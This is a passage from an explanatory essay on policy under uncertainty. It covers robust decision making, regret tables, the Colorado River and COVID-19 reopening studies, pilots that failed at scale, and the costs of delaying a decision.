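Yang and colleagues still had to assume how much each stage would reduce transmission, which they estimated from hospital records. If people complied less than expected, admissions would rise and the city would reach the next threshold sooner. The trigger therefore partly corrects for errors in the behavioral forecast, provided that the stricter stage still works and hospitals have enough time.

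### Plans that hold up when the forecast is wrong

The calculation for the settlement gave the two conversion rates equal probabilities, but a real government would rarely have evidence for any probabilities. RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and choose or redesign a plan that does reasonably well in most of those futures. A common measure is regret, the gap between a plan's result in one future and the best result any plan achieves in that future.

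This is the regret for three plans for the settlement, in millions, at four conversion rates:

| Conversion rate | Build now | Never build | Pilot, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 70% | 0 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| 90% | 0 | 57.5 | 20.8 |

The pilot is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest regret is less than half that of either alternative. This comparison depends on which futures are considered. If the government had good reason to rule out rates below 70%, building now would have no regret.

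The US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach in 2026 to compare rules for operating the reservoirs on the Colorado River. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach (Background)* (2026) describes the usual alternative, counting the share of simulated futures in which something goes wrong, such as Lake Powell falling too low to generate power. That share depends on which futures the modelers include. The bureau instead examined how widely each set of rules met its goals and in which river conditions it would probably fail (*Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty*, 2026). For the final study, analysts ran every set of rules through 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare, whose software the bureau uses.

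The bureau was testing its plans mainly against uncertain water supplies, whereas *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) included uncertain behavior, such as people's willingness to get vaccinated and how much more they would mix afterwards. It ran 78 plans for lifting COVID-19 restrictions through 20,000 futures. In three-quarters of the futures, a plan with fixed case thresholds kept deaths within 12 per 100,000 people of the best plan's result. A plan that began twice as cautiously and halved its caution on July 4, 2021 kept them within 6, while the corresponding gap in days of restrictions rose only from 238 to 240. A planner could find the better plan without knowing how many people would accept the vaccine.

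A test of this kind might have exposed the weakness in Transforming Rehabilitation. The ministry modeled only a 2% fall in the companies' work, but two years into the contracts the work was 16% to 48% below forecast. The ministry also assumed that 20% of the companies' costs were fixed, while the companies later reported 77%. If work fell by 2%, a company with income and costs of 100, whose income falls in line with its work, would lose 0.4 under the ministry's cost assumption and 1.5 under the companies' figure. If work fell by 30%, the losses would be 6 and 23.

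The ministry believes it could not have foreseen such a large fall, but it only needed to test one in the model. Part of the fall came from courts giving fewer community sentences, partly because they lacked confidence in the companies, so a local pilot might have missed the problem. But a pilot could have tested the new service itself, which the model could not do.

### When caution goes wrong

A successful pilot can fail at full scale. In Bangladesh, researchers offered poor rural households a subsidy to find work elsewhere during the hungry season before the harvest. Two randomized trials found strong gains in income and consumption, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season*. In 2017 the charity Evidence Action and its partners offered subsidies to more than 150,000 households, but the program had no meaningful effect on migration. The IGC, a research center on economic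 growth, suggests that changes in how the program was run may explain this. Evidence Action ended the program but said that subsidies might still work.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, changed how it checked for Child Benefit fraud between the pilot of its crackdown and the rollout. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that staff in the pilot first checked whether parents were still earning wages in the UK. At rollout HMRC had to use temporary staff, and it moved the check to the end because it judged it too difficult for them to do at the start.

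A pilot is worth much less when its results are unreliable. If the settlement's pilot identifies the right conversion rate only 80% of the time, the expected gain falls from 15.9 million to 6.4 million. Below about 77%, building at once is better. Larger stages run by ordinary staff make the results more reliable. In Bangladesh, the failure was discovered because the organizers tested the program again at scale.

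Delay also harms people who would have benefited. In 2022 the British government postponed until 2028 the transfer of 600,000 people from an older benefit to Universal Credit. These people were too ill or disabled to work fully, and the government estimated that 51% of them would have been better off on the new benefit, by about £130 a month. The purpose of the delay was to save nearly £1 billion, so the people who lost money did not get a better-tested policy in return. The government later dropped the delay and began moving this group in 2024.

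Officials can also put off an unpopular decision indefinitely by saying they need more evidence. The Thames plan's regular reviews make this harder, and the first one brought deadlines forward. Relocation planners who have to justify spending in each budget cycle face more pressure to postpone. For the settlement, the government could announce before the pilot that it will build if at least 64% of the households that said yes sign up by a fixed date, and cancel otherwise. At that rate, the settlement breaks even after accounting for the delay. Anyone who wanted to extend the pilot would then have to show that the extra information was worth more than the benefit lost by waiting.
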